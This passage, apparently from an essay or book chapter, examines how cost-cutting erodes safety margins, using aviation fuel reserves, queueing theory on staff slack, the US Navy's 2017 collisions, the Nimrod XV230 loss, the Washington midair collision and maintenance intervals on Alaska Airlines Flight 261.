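The inspectors had several reasons to suspect cost. In 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, had let Continental cut its en route reserve on international flights from 10% to 5%. On an eight-hour flight, that would cut the reserve from 48 minutes of fuel to 24. In February 2007 the airline told pilots it had a "strong desire" to reduce refuelling stops by Boeing 757s from Europe. In an October memo it complained of unwarranted extra fuel, which it warned "ultimately reduces profit sharing and possibly pension funding". According to ABC7 New York's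 *New document adds fuel to airline controversy*, that memo went to 4,500 pilots.

Continental denied putting efficiency before safety. It said the February bulletin was about coping with unusual headwinds, and that very large amounts of extra fuel do not necessarily make a flight safer. It also attributed a 9% fall in fuel use since 2002 to its fuel efficiency programme, and said its flights landed with 90 minutes of fuel on average.

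The DOT Office of Inspector General examined 20 Continental flights whose pilots had declared low fuel. All had landed with at least 45 minutes of fuel, and the average was 64 minutes. That is reassuring about those flights, but the sample is small. Even if the 20 landings had been chosen at random, the same arithmetic as for accident-free records gives a result compatible with up to about 14% of landings being below 45 minutes.

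Aircraft choice may have mattered as much as fuel loading. Pilots on one scheduled Continental flight from Barcelona declared minimum fuel 23 times in 2007. The airline used the 757 there, and an FAA inspector responsible for its 757 fleet was concerned about the aircraft's limited range on such long routes, even with full tanks. When the tanks are already full, a captain cannot add fuel as a precaution. The airline had used up part of the margin by assigning the 757 to the route, and could then only carry fewer passengers, stop on the way or hope for a prompt landing.

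In August 2006 an FAA inspector wrote that Continental's frequent fuel declarations suggested the airline might be using them as a "flight planning tool" to get to Newark instead of diverting. He warned that he would issue a violation if it continued. Yet FAA inspectors did not investigate 11 of the 12 incident reports that controllers filed the following year. Staff at one FAA office told investigators that they had never received the reports.

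The evidence shows that Continental put financial pressure on its pilots' fuel decisions, but not that this pressure caused the declarations. Headwinds, aircraft type, congestion and confusion over the word "minimum" could all have contributed. The FAA later reported no sign that any airline had broken the rules. It also admitted that it had no database of good practice to compare with airlines' attempts to save fuel. It could therefore check whether an airline met the legal minimum, but had little basis for judging how close to that minimum an airline could sensibly go.

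### A flight that left without its reserve

LaMia Flight 2933 is a clear case of an airline treating the reserve as fuel for the trip. On 28 November 2016 the small Bolivian charter company flew the Brazilian football team Chapecoense from Santa Cruz, Bolivia, towards Medellín, Colombia. The flight plan gave both the journey time and the aircraft's endurance as 4 hours 22 minutes. The rules also required fuel for contingencies, for reaching an alternate airport and for 30 minutes of holding. Colombian investigators found that the aircraft carried about 9,300 kg of fuel, more than two tonnes less than required.

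The LaMia flight had taken off without the fuel reserve, so it was short of fuel when controllers near Medellín made it hold to give priority to another aircraft with a suspected fuel leak. The crew asked for priority late and declared an emergency even later. All four engines stopped for lack of fuel, and 71 of the 77 people aboard died.

Cost is an obvious possible reason for not stopping to refuel. A stop would have taken time and money, and the captain had a motive to avoid it as a part-owner of the airline, though nobody can now ask him why he didn't stop. The case is also poor evidence about data-based fuel planning, because LaMia had no statistical justification for what it did and broke the rules by a wide margin.

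### One storm, many aircraft

The case for planning fuel from data is much stronger on an ordinary day than in a storm. Ordinary delays are mostly unrelated, as when one aircraft meets an unexpected headwind and another has to wait for a runway. A storm delays many flights at once, fills the airports meant to take diverted flights, and may make landing there difficult too.

An airline might have 30 flights due in the same region every evening, each with a 1% chance of using more fuel than planned. If the flights are independent, five or more will use more than planned on the same evening about once in 230 years. If every overrun comes from a storm that affects all 30 flights, all 30 will do so about once every 100 evenings, overwhelming any nearby airport with room for only four extra aircraft. The airline's records would show the same 1% rate in both cases, so statistics on individual flights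 cannot distinguish between them.

Valencia airport came under this kind of strain on 26 July 2012, when thunderstorms reached Madrid. Three Ryanair crews held for between 50 and 69 minutes, then diverted to Valencia. All three declared a fuel emergency when they calculated that they would land with less than the final reserve. Ireland's aviation regulator, which oversaw Ryanair, found that the aircraft had departed with more fuel than their flight plans required and still had more than the minimum for the diversion when they left Madrid for Valencia.

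However, the plans had assumed a normal trip to Valencia. The three aircraft had a longer journey because they had been holding south-west of Madrid, and controllers were dealing with many other diverted flights. The regulator advised Ryanair to review its fuel policy and to consider giving crews guidance for busy airports in bad weather. That is a criticism of planning close to the minimum on such a night, but it does not show that the pilots had been trying to save money.

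Thirteen years later, another Ryanair flight came much closer to running out of fuel. On 3 October 2025, a Boeing 737 flown by Malta Air left Pisa for Glasgow Prestwick with 177 people aboard, and flew into Storm Amy. It eventually landed in Manchester with 363 kg of fuel, according to UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) findings reported in UK Aviation News' *Boeing 737 lands at Manchester with just 363kg of fuel* (2026). The planned final reserve was 1,101 kg. The remaining fuel would have lasted about ten minutes at the rate used to calculate that reserve, though newspapers have disagreed over how long it would have lasted.

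The crew had prepared for bad weather. Ryanair had sent a briefing on the storm the day before, and LBC reported that the crew loaded two tonnes of extra fuel. Carrying that much for three hours cost about $160, by the earlier estimate. They had also chosen Manchester as their preferred alternate because the forecast was better there.

At Prestwick, warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, forced the pilots to abandon two landings, the second only about 15 metres above the ground. They asked to divert to Manchester, which refused. According to To Thema Online's *Πανικός σε πτήση*, the pilots discussed declaring an emergency so they could land there, but agreed that their situation was not yet serious enough. Edinburgh accepted them five minutes later. Dagens PS reported that the forecast for Edinburgh included no windshear warning, although it did mention that other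 aircraft had earlier abandoned their landings.

Windshear then forced the pilots to abandon the landing at Edinburgh as well, with about 2,100 kg of fuel remaining. They expected to reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kg, but when they entered the route into the aircraft's computer, it predicted 300 kg, according to Centrum.cz's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo*. They declared an emergency and diverted there. The captain thought another attempt at Edinburgh would be riskier, since a fourth warning could have left them without enough fuel to divert. Under heavy workload and stress, neither pilot considered Newcastle, which was closer. The AAIB concluded that they probably did not have enough fuel for another failed approach at Manchester.

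The AAIB could not establish why Manchester had refused the first request, but pointed to a breakdown in communication within the airport. Manchester's procedures called for it to accept the flight if it had room. It has since reminded the companies involved that the airport, not the ground-handling firm, makes this decision.

The findings reported by Centrum.cz and Ottopagine's *Ryanair da Pisa atterrò con 363 chili di carburante* do not suggest that the crew skimped on fuel to save money. The crew added two tonnes, nearly twice the final reserve. Without it, the aircraft would have had almost no fuel left after Edinburgh, unless the crew had diverted sooner. The reserve worked in the sense that it covered a shortfall of 738 kg and no one was hurt. But the plan assumed Manchester would be available, and when it was not, the crew used up fuel at an airport in the path of the same storm.

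Storms have left other airlines' aircraft short of fuel in much the same way. On 21 December 2023, strong winds disrupted flights across northern Britain, and a TUI Boeing 787 arriving from Cancún had to hold near Manchester. The AAIB found that East Midlands, the planned alternate, refused it for lack of capacity. The crew went to Birmingham instead, where windshear forced them to abandon their first approach, and they declared an emergency. Controllers then cleared another aircraft to land first, which added 25 nautical miles to the flight, according to The Independent. *B788, en-route, northern UK, 2023* records that the aircraft landed with 1,250 kg of fuel, more than 650 kg below its final reserve. The crew had loaded 984 kg of extra fuel for the expected winds, enough for 15 minutes, but AeroInside's *TUI B788 at Birmingham on Dec 21st 2023, landed below minimum fuel* (2025) notes that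 the tanks had room for significantly more.

The AAIB (2016) found that in November 2015 a regional jet diverted from Dublin to Belfast because of high winds, and bad weather there delayed its landing until it had less fuel than its final reserve. Two Australian crews had a similar problem with fog in June 2013. A Virgin 737 bound for Adelaide diverted to its alternate, where its crew let a Qantas jet land first because they mistakenly believed it had less fuel. According to AVweb's *ATSB*, the Virgin aircraft then landed in almost no visibility and had 15 minutes of fuel left when it stopped.

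These cases come from investigators' files, so they are weak evidence of how often such landings happen. They do suggest that an extra tonne or so of fuel gives less protection in a storm than it appears to. Each airline checks that its own flight can reach an alternate airport. If 12 flights name the same alternate and it has room for four, all 12 plans can be lawful even though only four can work. Mayday calls do not solve this, because giving one aircraft priority delays another.

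An airline can adapt statistical planning to some of this. It can keep separate records for windy days, track the size of the worst overruns as well as their number, and tell crews in advance to carry extra fuel. Ryanair's storm briefing was a step in that direction. But data on past fuel use cannot show how many other flights are counting on the same alternate on a given night. An airline needs that information from the airport and the other airlines before its aircraft takes off. Without it, it is safest to trim fuel only on days when the weather is good across the whole region, and savings measured on those days do not justify carrying less on others.

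## Spare crews, training time and staff cover

Managers have no gauge that shows how much spare staff time is left, as pilots do for fuel. On an ordinary day, an idle mechanic or air traffic controller looks like waste. Queueing theory, first developed to work out how many lines a telephone exchange needs, gives a rough idea of how much those people help on a bad day.

### Why a busy team falls behind

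Consider a single mechanic who repairs faults in the order they come in. The mechanic's utilisation, u, is the share of working time that repairs take up on average. In the simplest model, faults arrive at random and repair times vary at random around their average. Over a long period, the number of jobs in the workshop must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, and it follows that the workshop is u times as likely to hold n + 1 jobs as n. Adding up the probabilities gives an average of u/(1 − u) jobs. A new job has to wait for the ones already there, so

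Mean wait = u/(1 − u) × average repair time

| Utilisation | Mean wait, in repair times | Hours to clear a 10-hour backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 |
| 80% | 4 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 100 |
| 95% | 19 | 200 |

The wait in the last column is long because the mechanic can work on the backlog only when new faults leave some time free. At 95% utilisation, the mechanic has three free minutes in each hour. Raising utilisation from 90% to 95% gets about 6% more work out of the mechanic and more than doubles the wait. The saving appears in the workshop's budget, but the people who have to wait longer are those who need the machine.

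The formula exaggerates the wait when work is more regular. If every repair took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. If faults also arrived at fixed intervals, the mechanic could be busy 99% of the time without keeping anyone waiting. Waits are also shorter in larger teams. When two mechanics share one queue and are each busy 90% of the time, a new job waits an average of about 4.3 repair times, compared with nine for a mechanic working alone. Planners therefore have sound reasons to run scheduled work and big teams closer to full capacity.

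Real crews rarely let a queue grow as long as the formula predicts. They work late, hurry or skip a check, and a team that copes by dropping preventive work also risks the capability trap. Jobs still finish roughly on time, so the manager sees little sign that the team has run out of slack. A manager who cannot add people can reduce the load, as the FAA does when it cuts flights because it is short of controllers.

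### When one full unit stops another

Spare capacity also keeps problems in one department from spreading to others. *Going Solid*, a 2005 paper by Richard Cook and Jens Rasmussen, describes what happens in hospitals without it. The title is a term from boiler operation. A pocket of steam normally sits above the water in a boiler and absorbs changes in the water's volume. When water fills the whole boiler, engineers say it has gone solid, and a little extra inflow raises the pressure sharply.

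Hospitals once had enough slack to absorb a short surge of patients in the department where it occurred. Cook and Rasmussen argued that modern management and information systems helped hospitals remove this slack as inefficiency. Work in one area could then depend critically on a trivial event far away. For example, a patient ready to go home may keep a ward bed while waiting for transport. A second patient then cannot leave intensive care, a third cannot leave the operating theatre, and the surgeon has to postpone an urgent operation. With one empty bed anywhere along the chain, the late transport would have delayed only the first patient.

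Merging teams can link them in the same way. The two mechanics who share a queue get through it faster on average, but if they used to serve separate workshops, a bad week in one now delays repairs in the other. The merger is still worthwhile if bad weeks are unrelated, but much less so if both workshops get busy at once, as airports do in a storm. The benefit also depends on each mechanic being able to do the other's job.

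### The US Navy's ships in Japan

In the early 2000s the US Navy cut the crews of its surface ships and shortened training to save money. New ship's officers had spent months in a classroom before going to sea, but from 2003 the Navy gave them computer discs to study aboard, with help from more experienced officers. Each cut made the effects of the other worse, because a smaller crew now had to do the ship's work and more of the teaching.

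By 2009 senior admirals were worried about the results. They asked a panel led by Phillip Balisle, a retired vice admiral, to find the root causes of the "negative trends" they were seeing, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Surface Force Readiness* (2010). The panel's report, which Wheeler (2012) called "a brutal assessment" in *Is the Fleet Steaming Forward ... Or Backward?*, found that the Navy had underfunded ship maintenance for years. Wheeler is a critic of the Navy, but the Navy itself concluded in 2010 that decisions meant to make the surface force more efficient had harmed the ships' readiness and shortened their service lives, according to *Military Readiness* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

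Meanwhile, from 2006 the Navy doubled the number of ships based overseas, which let them respond to a crisis faster and spend more time where commanders wanted them. In May 2015 GAO found that the schedules of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan included no dedicated training periods. Their crews trained while under way or in the limited time between voyages, according to testimony quoted by CNN (2017). The Navy planned to add training periods but had not done so by September 2017.

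If the schedule does not protect training time, delays in other work will reduce it. Suppose a ship plans 36 weeks of missions, 10 weeks of maintenance and 6 weeks of training in a year. If maintenance overruns by three weeks and the missions cannot move, the crew loses half its training, even though the overrun takes up only 6% of the year. Commanders will notice a missed mission at once, but they may not notice a missed exercise until the crew needs the skill.

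A Navy certification records that a crew has demonstrated a particular skill, such as seamanship or air warfare. By June 2017, 37% of the certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired, more than five times the share two years earlier. Over two-thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months, according to Navy Times' *New evidence of dismal readiness among Navy's Japan-based ships* (2017). TMJ4's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific Fleet* reported that the most common reason given was the ships' operational schedule. Maintenance waivers were also increasing, according to USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017).

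Crews were also short of time for their ordinary work. A Navy study in 2014 found that sailors did 90 hours of productive work a week, but the Navy allowed for only 70 when it decided how many people a ship needed. That is a utilisation of 129%. The queueing formula doesn't apply above 100%, because the backlog keeps growing until people give up sleep or leave work undone.

### Errors on the bridge

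On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. On 21 August the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. VOA counted the second collision as the fourth major incident in the Pacific Fleet that year.

The Navy concluded that both collisions were avoidable and found serious errors by the people on watch. The Fitzgerald had the container ship on its starboard side, so it had a duty to give way. The officer in charge of the bridge did not manoeuvre in time or call the captain, as standing orders required.

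On the McCain, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. While transferring the controls, the crew unknowingly moved the steering to the second sailor's console as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The crew then slowed one propeller shaft but not the other, which helped to turn the ship into the tanker's path.

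Some of the McCain's watchstanders were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different steering system, and they had not had enough training on the McCain's. The loan worked only if the borrowed sailors could do the job, even though it would have filled the gap on a staffing chart. The difference between the two ships mattered within minutes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, put more weight on the organisation. It found that the probable cause of the McCain collision was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. In the Fitzgerald collision, it named the bridge team's failure to act as the probable cause and the Navy's poor oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue as a contributing factor.

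The difference between the two findings seems right. The McCain's crew misunderstood a console, and the shortage of training is directly relevant to that mistake. The link is weaker for the Fitzgerald, because calling the captain takes no special skill and only a few seconds. A tired crew might be more likely to miss a ship or put off a call, but a rested crew can make the same mistakes.

The expired certifications are better evidence of how the schedule had harmed training across the fleet than of why the USS Fitzgerald and USS McCain had collisions. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) cited documents in which GAO found that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain six of ten. The Navy objected to these findings, but CNN reported that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certifications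 for seamanship and other skills. Even if certification made no difference to the chance of a collision, two ships picked at random from the 11 would both have expired certifications about half the time.

### Nimrod XV230

Britain's Ministry of Defence lost an aircraft after years of cuts and reorganisation among the people who kept its equipment safe. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, was flying over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when its crew received warnings of fire and smoke, within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led a two-year inquiry for the government, gave this account in a speech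 to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot air duct. According to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, manufacturers had introduced this hazard into the design in three steps, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Haddon-Cave argues that the cuts made the MOD less able to find the hazard, though they did not create it.

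A team reviewing the Nimrod fleet had warned the MOD in 1998 that staffing was low, experience was declining, and the force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people. At a meeting that September, the team's report was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In the same year, the government's Strategic Defence Review began a long series of savings and reorganisations, which Haddon-Cave traces in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*.

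The Defence Logistics Organisation (DLO), which the MOD created in 2000 to support the equipment of all three services, had to make three sets of savings. The government cut the defence budget by 3% over three years and assumed a further 3% efficiency saving each year for four years. The DLO also had a "Strategic Goal" of cutting its output costs by 20% by 2005–06. The MOD deducted expected savings from budgets at the start of each year, so a unit that failed to find them ran short of cash.

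General Sir Sam Cowan, the DLO's first chief, told the inquiry that he had chosen the 20% himself and that it could have been 15% or 25%. He had not assessed the overall risk. In his defence, he said that the figure was an aspiration, that he had not imposed arbitrary cuts on individual teams, and that staff would assess each measure for risk before carrying it out. Haddon-Cave rejected this. He thought that people lower down had taken the goal as an order, and that the combined effect of the measures needed its own assessment. By mid-2002 the DLO had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. Even a careful assessment of each would probably not have shown how much attention they took up together.

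The cuts to stocks of spare parts show how easily a buffer can be mistaken for waste. RAF analysts found that about half of stock items might be inactive at any one time, but fewer than 10% were inactive in the long term. Selling everything that had not moved recently would therefore include many parts that the RAF was going to need. Haddon-Cave thought that the MOD may have thrown away useful spares and later bought them again.

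By September 2002, with nearly half the time gone, the DLO had achieved savings of only 5.6% against a target of 20%. The consultants McKinsey calculated that each day's delay in making the changes cost £1.7 million, and the DLO accepted their recommendation to cut staff by 20 to 40%. British forces were already in Afghanistan and invaded Iraq six months later, so demand on the logistics staff rose as their numbers were due to fall. The Nimrods also had to stay in service longer, because their replacement was delayed from 2005 to 2009 and then to 2010. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, said he had "no idea" whether he could meet the target, but felt bound to try because he had been posted to the job.

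### Fewer people to check the work

In the 1990s the RAF had a chief engineer with overall responsibility for airworthiness. A team of five officers worked full time visiting and auditing the groups that managed each aircraft type. Over the next few years the MOD abolished the chief engineer's post and ended the full audits. In 2002 it folded the RAF's flight safety inspectorate into a new centre for all three services, whose right to audit stopped at headquarters level.

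Responsibility for the Nimrod passed to a project team that also had to deliver savings, negotiate support contracts and meet the demands of two wars. The team's leader, George Baber, worked under a director who oversaw about 25 such teams. Baber's immediate managers were a navigator, then a supply officer, then a pilot, and he did not report to an engineer until 2005. The letter that gave him his authority in 2003 set out his responsibility for airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs.

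Baber's team had to produce a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe for its intended use. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The MOD paid BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, to do most of it. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot duct, but gave the impression that it had finished. The Nimrod team then classified the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

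Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Past flights were weak evidence of safety, as they had been for the space shuttle. The MOD also had a direct warning in November 2004, when a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod.

Auditors also missed the problem. In February 2004 they called the team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust". In a second audit in September 2005, auditors found that the team dealt adequately with safety and airworthiness in most of its activities, and they praised how it managed its hazard data. That data included the fire hazard, but with the wrong classification. An auditor who checks that a team keeps a hazard log can give it a good mark without noticing that an entry is wrong.

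### How much the cuts contributed

Haddon-Cave called organisational pressures and failures a significant cause of the loss. He argued that cuts and reorganisation distracted the Nimrod team and weakened the checks on it, so the team gave too little attention to the safety case. In his view, a competent safety case would have found the hazard and prevented the accident. He said the pressures partly explained the personal failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them. In his 2013 speech, he listed the cuts and reorganisation together as one of seven steps to the accident.

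The last part of this argument is the best supported. The hazard was already in the safety case, and engineers could have dealt with it if they had assessed it properly. It is less certain that the cuts led to the poor safety case. Baber told the inquiry that business decisions had gained influence at the expense of airworthiness, and MOD documents from the time support him. The DLO's business plan for 2003 listed 12 top risks, none of them about safety. A safety report from the same year said that aircraft had gone without modifications to improve airworthiness because of a lack of money, although it maintained that airworthiness had not suffered.

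But the cuts do not explain why BAE left so many hazards open, or why QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read. BAE disputed the basis of the inquiry's findings, saying the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some of the weakening of oversight also came too late to harm the safety case, which was finished in March 2005. On 1 April 2005 the MOD removed a layer of senior officers from the chain of responsibility above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned". That change could at most have made it less likely that someone would reopen the case.

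The effects of having less money and of constant reorganisation are also hard to separate. Staff who have to learn a new structure every year will be distracted even if their budget is steady. Haddon-Cave argues that the wish to save money drove most of the reorganisation, which makes cost pressure an indirect cause even where no one removed a particular check. About 25 teams worked under the same director and faced similar targets. Comparing their safety cases with the Nimrod's would help separate the effect of these shared pressures from the failings of Baber's team and its contractors, since equally poor safety cases would suggest that the pressures mattered more.

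*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a self-published critique of the inquiry, argues that the decline began earlier. It says that the MOD had been running down its airworthiness system under a policy from January 1988, and that internal audits had warned about this throughout the 1990s. Haddon-Cave regarded the 1990s as the best period for airworthiness in recent years. If the critique is right, the savings targets after 1998 continued a decline that Haddon-Cave blamed them for starting. That would weaken his account of the dates but strengthen the case that savings had reduced safety.

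### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter just before landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. A shortage of air traffic controllers is an obvious possible cause of such an accident, so the investigators' findings are a useful test of how much understaffing explains.

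The NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed and said that staffing levels alone had not caused the crash, according to the broadcaster KION. However, one controller was handling both the helicopters and the aircraft using the runways, jobs normally split between two positions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he was managing 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters, in the last 90 seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists high workload during elevated traffic among the contributing factors, because it left controllers less able to watch for conflicts and give timely warnings.

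A tower can therefore have enough people on duty and still have too little cover at a particular desk. Suppose the two positions each keep a controller busy 45% of the time. With a controller at each, a new task waits on average for about 0.8 times the length of a typical task. If one controller takes both, that controller is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to nine times the length of a typical task. These figures are invented, and a controller switches between tasks instead of taking them strictly in turn, but combining two quiet positions can leave one controller very busy, which a count of staff on duty would not show.

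The controller said he had felt "overwhelmed". The Washington Times reported that he told a supervisor this minutes before the collision, but KION reported that a controller told investigators. If the Washington Times is right, the supervisor had a few minutes to separate the two positions.

Most of the NTSB's criticism concerned the airspace. The board's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). Helicopters could fly directly beneath landing airliners, and no procedure guaranteed a safe distance between them. Controllers often relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. The Black Hawk's crew said they had the jet in sight, but investigators believe they were looking at a different aircraft. The helicopter was also above its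 published altitude, and its crew missed part of a tower message because another transmission blocked it, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

The FAA did not adequately analyse its records of repeated close encounters near the airport, or act in time on local controllers' concerns about known areas of conflict. The Army had no programme to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews routinely flew above the route's altitude limit. These failures resemble NASA's acceptance of damaged seals more than they resemble a queue at a busy workshop.

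A second controller might have warned the crews in time. The NTSB found that an improved collision-avoidance system could also have alerted the jet's pilots to the helicopter 59 seconds before impact. But an extra controller would not have moved the helicopter route, and even on a quieter night, the crew of a Black Hawk flying too high could still have mistaken one set of lights for another.

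## Tests, inspections and upgrades put off

A crew short of time can put off a test more easily than a repair, because a failed standby pump looks just like a working one until someone tests it or needs it. Lengthening the time between tests, called the test interval, saves money straight away, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much protection is lost.

### What a longer interval does

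Suppose a standby pump fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and its operator tests it every T hours and repairs any fault immediately. When t hours have passed since the last test, the probability that the pump has failed is about rt, provided rt is small. This probability climbs steadily from zero just after one test to rT just before the next, so on average

Mean unavailability of one pump ≈ rT/2

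Now suppose the plant has two pumps, either of which can do the job, and the operator tests them together. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed is about (rt)². Averaging this over the interval gives

Mean unavailability of both pumps ≈ (rT)²/3

If r is 0.00001 per hour, or about one failure every 11 years, a single pump tested monthly is unavailable 0.37% of the time, and two pumps are unavailable together for about one hour in 56,000. With quarterly tests, the figures are 1.1% and one hour in 6,300. Tripling the interval triples the risk for a plant with one pump and multiplies it by nine for a plant with two. Testing the two pumps alternately cuts their combined figure by more than a third without adding any tests, because they are never both at the end of a long untested period.

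A common-cause failure can disable both pumps at once, for example if a mechanic fits the same wrong seal to each. If 5% of each pump's failures have a shared cause, both pumps will be unavailable for about one hour in 5,000 with monthly tests and one in 1,400 with quarterly tests. With monthly tests, having a second pump then makes total failure about 18 times less likely, compared with more than 200 times if the pumps failed independently.

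Moving to quarterly tests now adds more than three times as much risk as it did for independent pumps. It multiplies the risk by only 3.5, but the risk was higher to begin with.

Testing has a cost in safety too. If each test takes a pump out of service for d hours, it adds d/T to the pump's unavailability:

Total unavailability ≈ rT/2 + d/T

The total is lowest when T = √(2d/r).

| Test interval | Total unavailability, 2-hour test | Total unavailability, 24-hour test |
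|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Three months | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| One year | 4.4% | 4.7% |

The best interval between pump tests is about 26 days if each test takes two hours, and three months if it takes 24 hours. Running the 24-hour test every month instead makes the pump less likely to be available. Tests can also wear out equipment, and a technician may leave a valve in the wrong position afterwards. An operator may therefore have a good safety argument for a longer interval, but only with reasonable estimates of the pump's failure rate and how long each test takes it out of service.

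The formulas assume a constant failure rate, which suits random faults but not parts that wear out. Such a part may be very unlikely to fail for thousands of hours and then become very likely to. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), when engineers understand how a part fails, they usually schedule two complete inspection cycles before they expect it to fail. A crew can then miss one inspection and still find the damage at the next. If engineers are unsure how the part fails, they normally schedule more than two.

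### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. Dekker uses the accident as his main example of drift. In the aircraft's tail, a long screw called the jackscrew turned inside a bronze nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, which controls pitch. The nut's threads had worn down, and when the last of them sheared off, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up.

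Mechanics protected those threads by routinely greasing the screw and nut and, at longer intervals, measuring the play between them to see how far the nut had worn. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* traces how both intervals grew. The airline scheduled the wear check by calendar months from 1988 and did the same for greasing from 1996, so some of the figures in flight hours depend on how much the aircraft were flying.

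| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | About 6,400 (26 months) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months |
| 1996 | About 2,550 (8 months) | About 9,550 (30 months) |
| After the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

Investigators could not determine what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for lengthening the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. They also found no information on how it had justified the 1988 change to the wear check, which would have needed FAA approval. In 1996 the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Alaska Airlines accepted the eight-month greasing interval because the manufacturer had recently raised its own recommendation to 3,600 hours.

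The FAA also approved a longer interval between major maintenance visits that year, after the airline submitted the histories of five aircraft. Mechanics did the wear check at every second visit, so its interval grew too, from 26 months to 30, although nobody had considered that change separately. Measured in flight hours, the interval grew by about half, because the aircraft were also flying more each month.

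The manufacturer's recommendation had little engineering behind it. In 1964 the manufacturer's designers specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours, and its first maintenance guides gave 600 to 900 hours. The group that later chose 3,600 hours did not consider the 600-to-900-hour figure, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change. An FAA official testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the longer interval, so the recommendation Alaska relied on rested partly on airlines' own trouble-free records.

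After the crash, Alaska Airlines attributed its longer greasing interval to "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). The NTSB replied, in effect, that a lack of recorded problems does not justify doing a critical task less often.

The longer intervals for greasing and wear checks each made the other more dangerous. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 hours between its last wear check and the crash, and the airline recorded three greasings in that time. At the 1987 interval there would have been about 17. One poor greasing therefore mattered far more, and mechanics had fewer chances to find the wear it caused. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing thought the job took about an hour, whereas Boeing estimated 4.5 person-hours.

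At the last wear check, in September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector measured 1.02 mm of play, exactly the maximum allowed, and planned to replace the nut. Mechanics were struggling to get parts, and the aircraft's planned departure was listed as "doubtful" in a shift note. A lead mechanic then crossed out the replacement and asked for another measurement. The recheck measurement was 0.84 mm, and the aircraft went back into service. Both readings were within the limit, but the NTSB found that this type of check was very unreliable. In its tests, measuring tools made by Alaska gave readings up to 0.13 mm too low, although the airline disputed that it had made the one used in 1997.

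The NTSB estimated that the threads would start to slip at about 2.4 mm of wear. To reach that point from either 1997 reading in 9,000 hours, the nut must have worn by an average of at least 0.15 mm per 1,000 hours, about six times the expected rate. This was unusual, but the manufacturer had reports of similar rates on six jackscrews in 1967, and another airline reported a case in 1990. If Alaska had kept to the manufacturer's limit of about 7,000 hours between wear checks, a check would have been due at least 1,800 hours before the crash. At a steady rate of wear, the mechanics would have found about 2 mm of play, twice the amount allowed.

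Boeing argued that the nut had redundancy because it had two separate spirals of thread. The second spiral protected against a crack in the first, but both carried the load on every flight, and the same lack of grease wore them both down.

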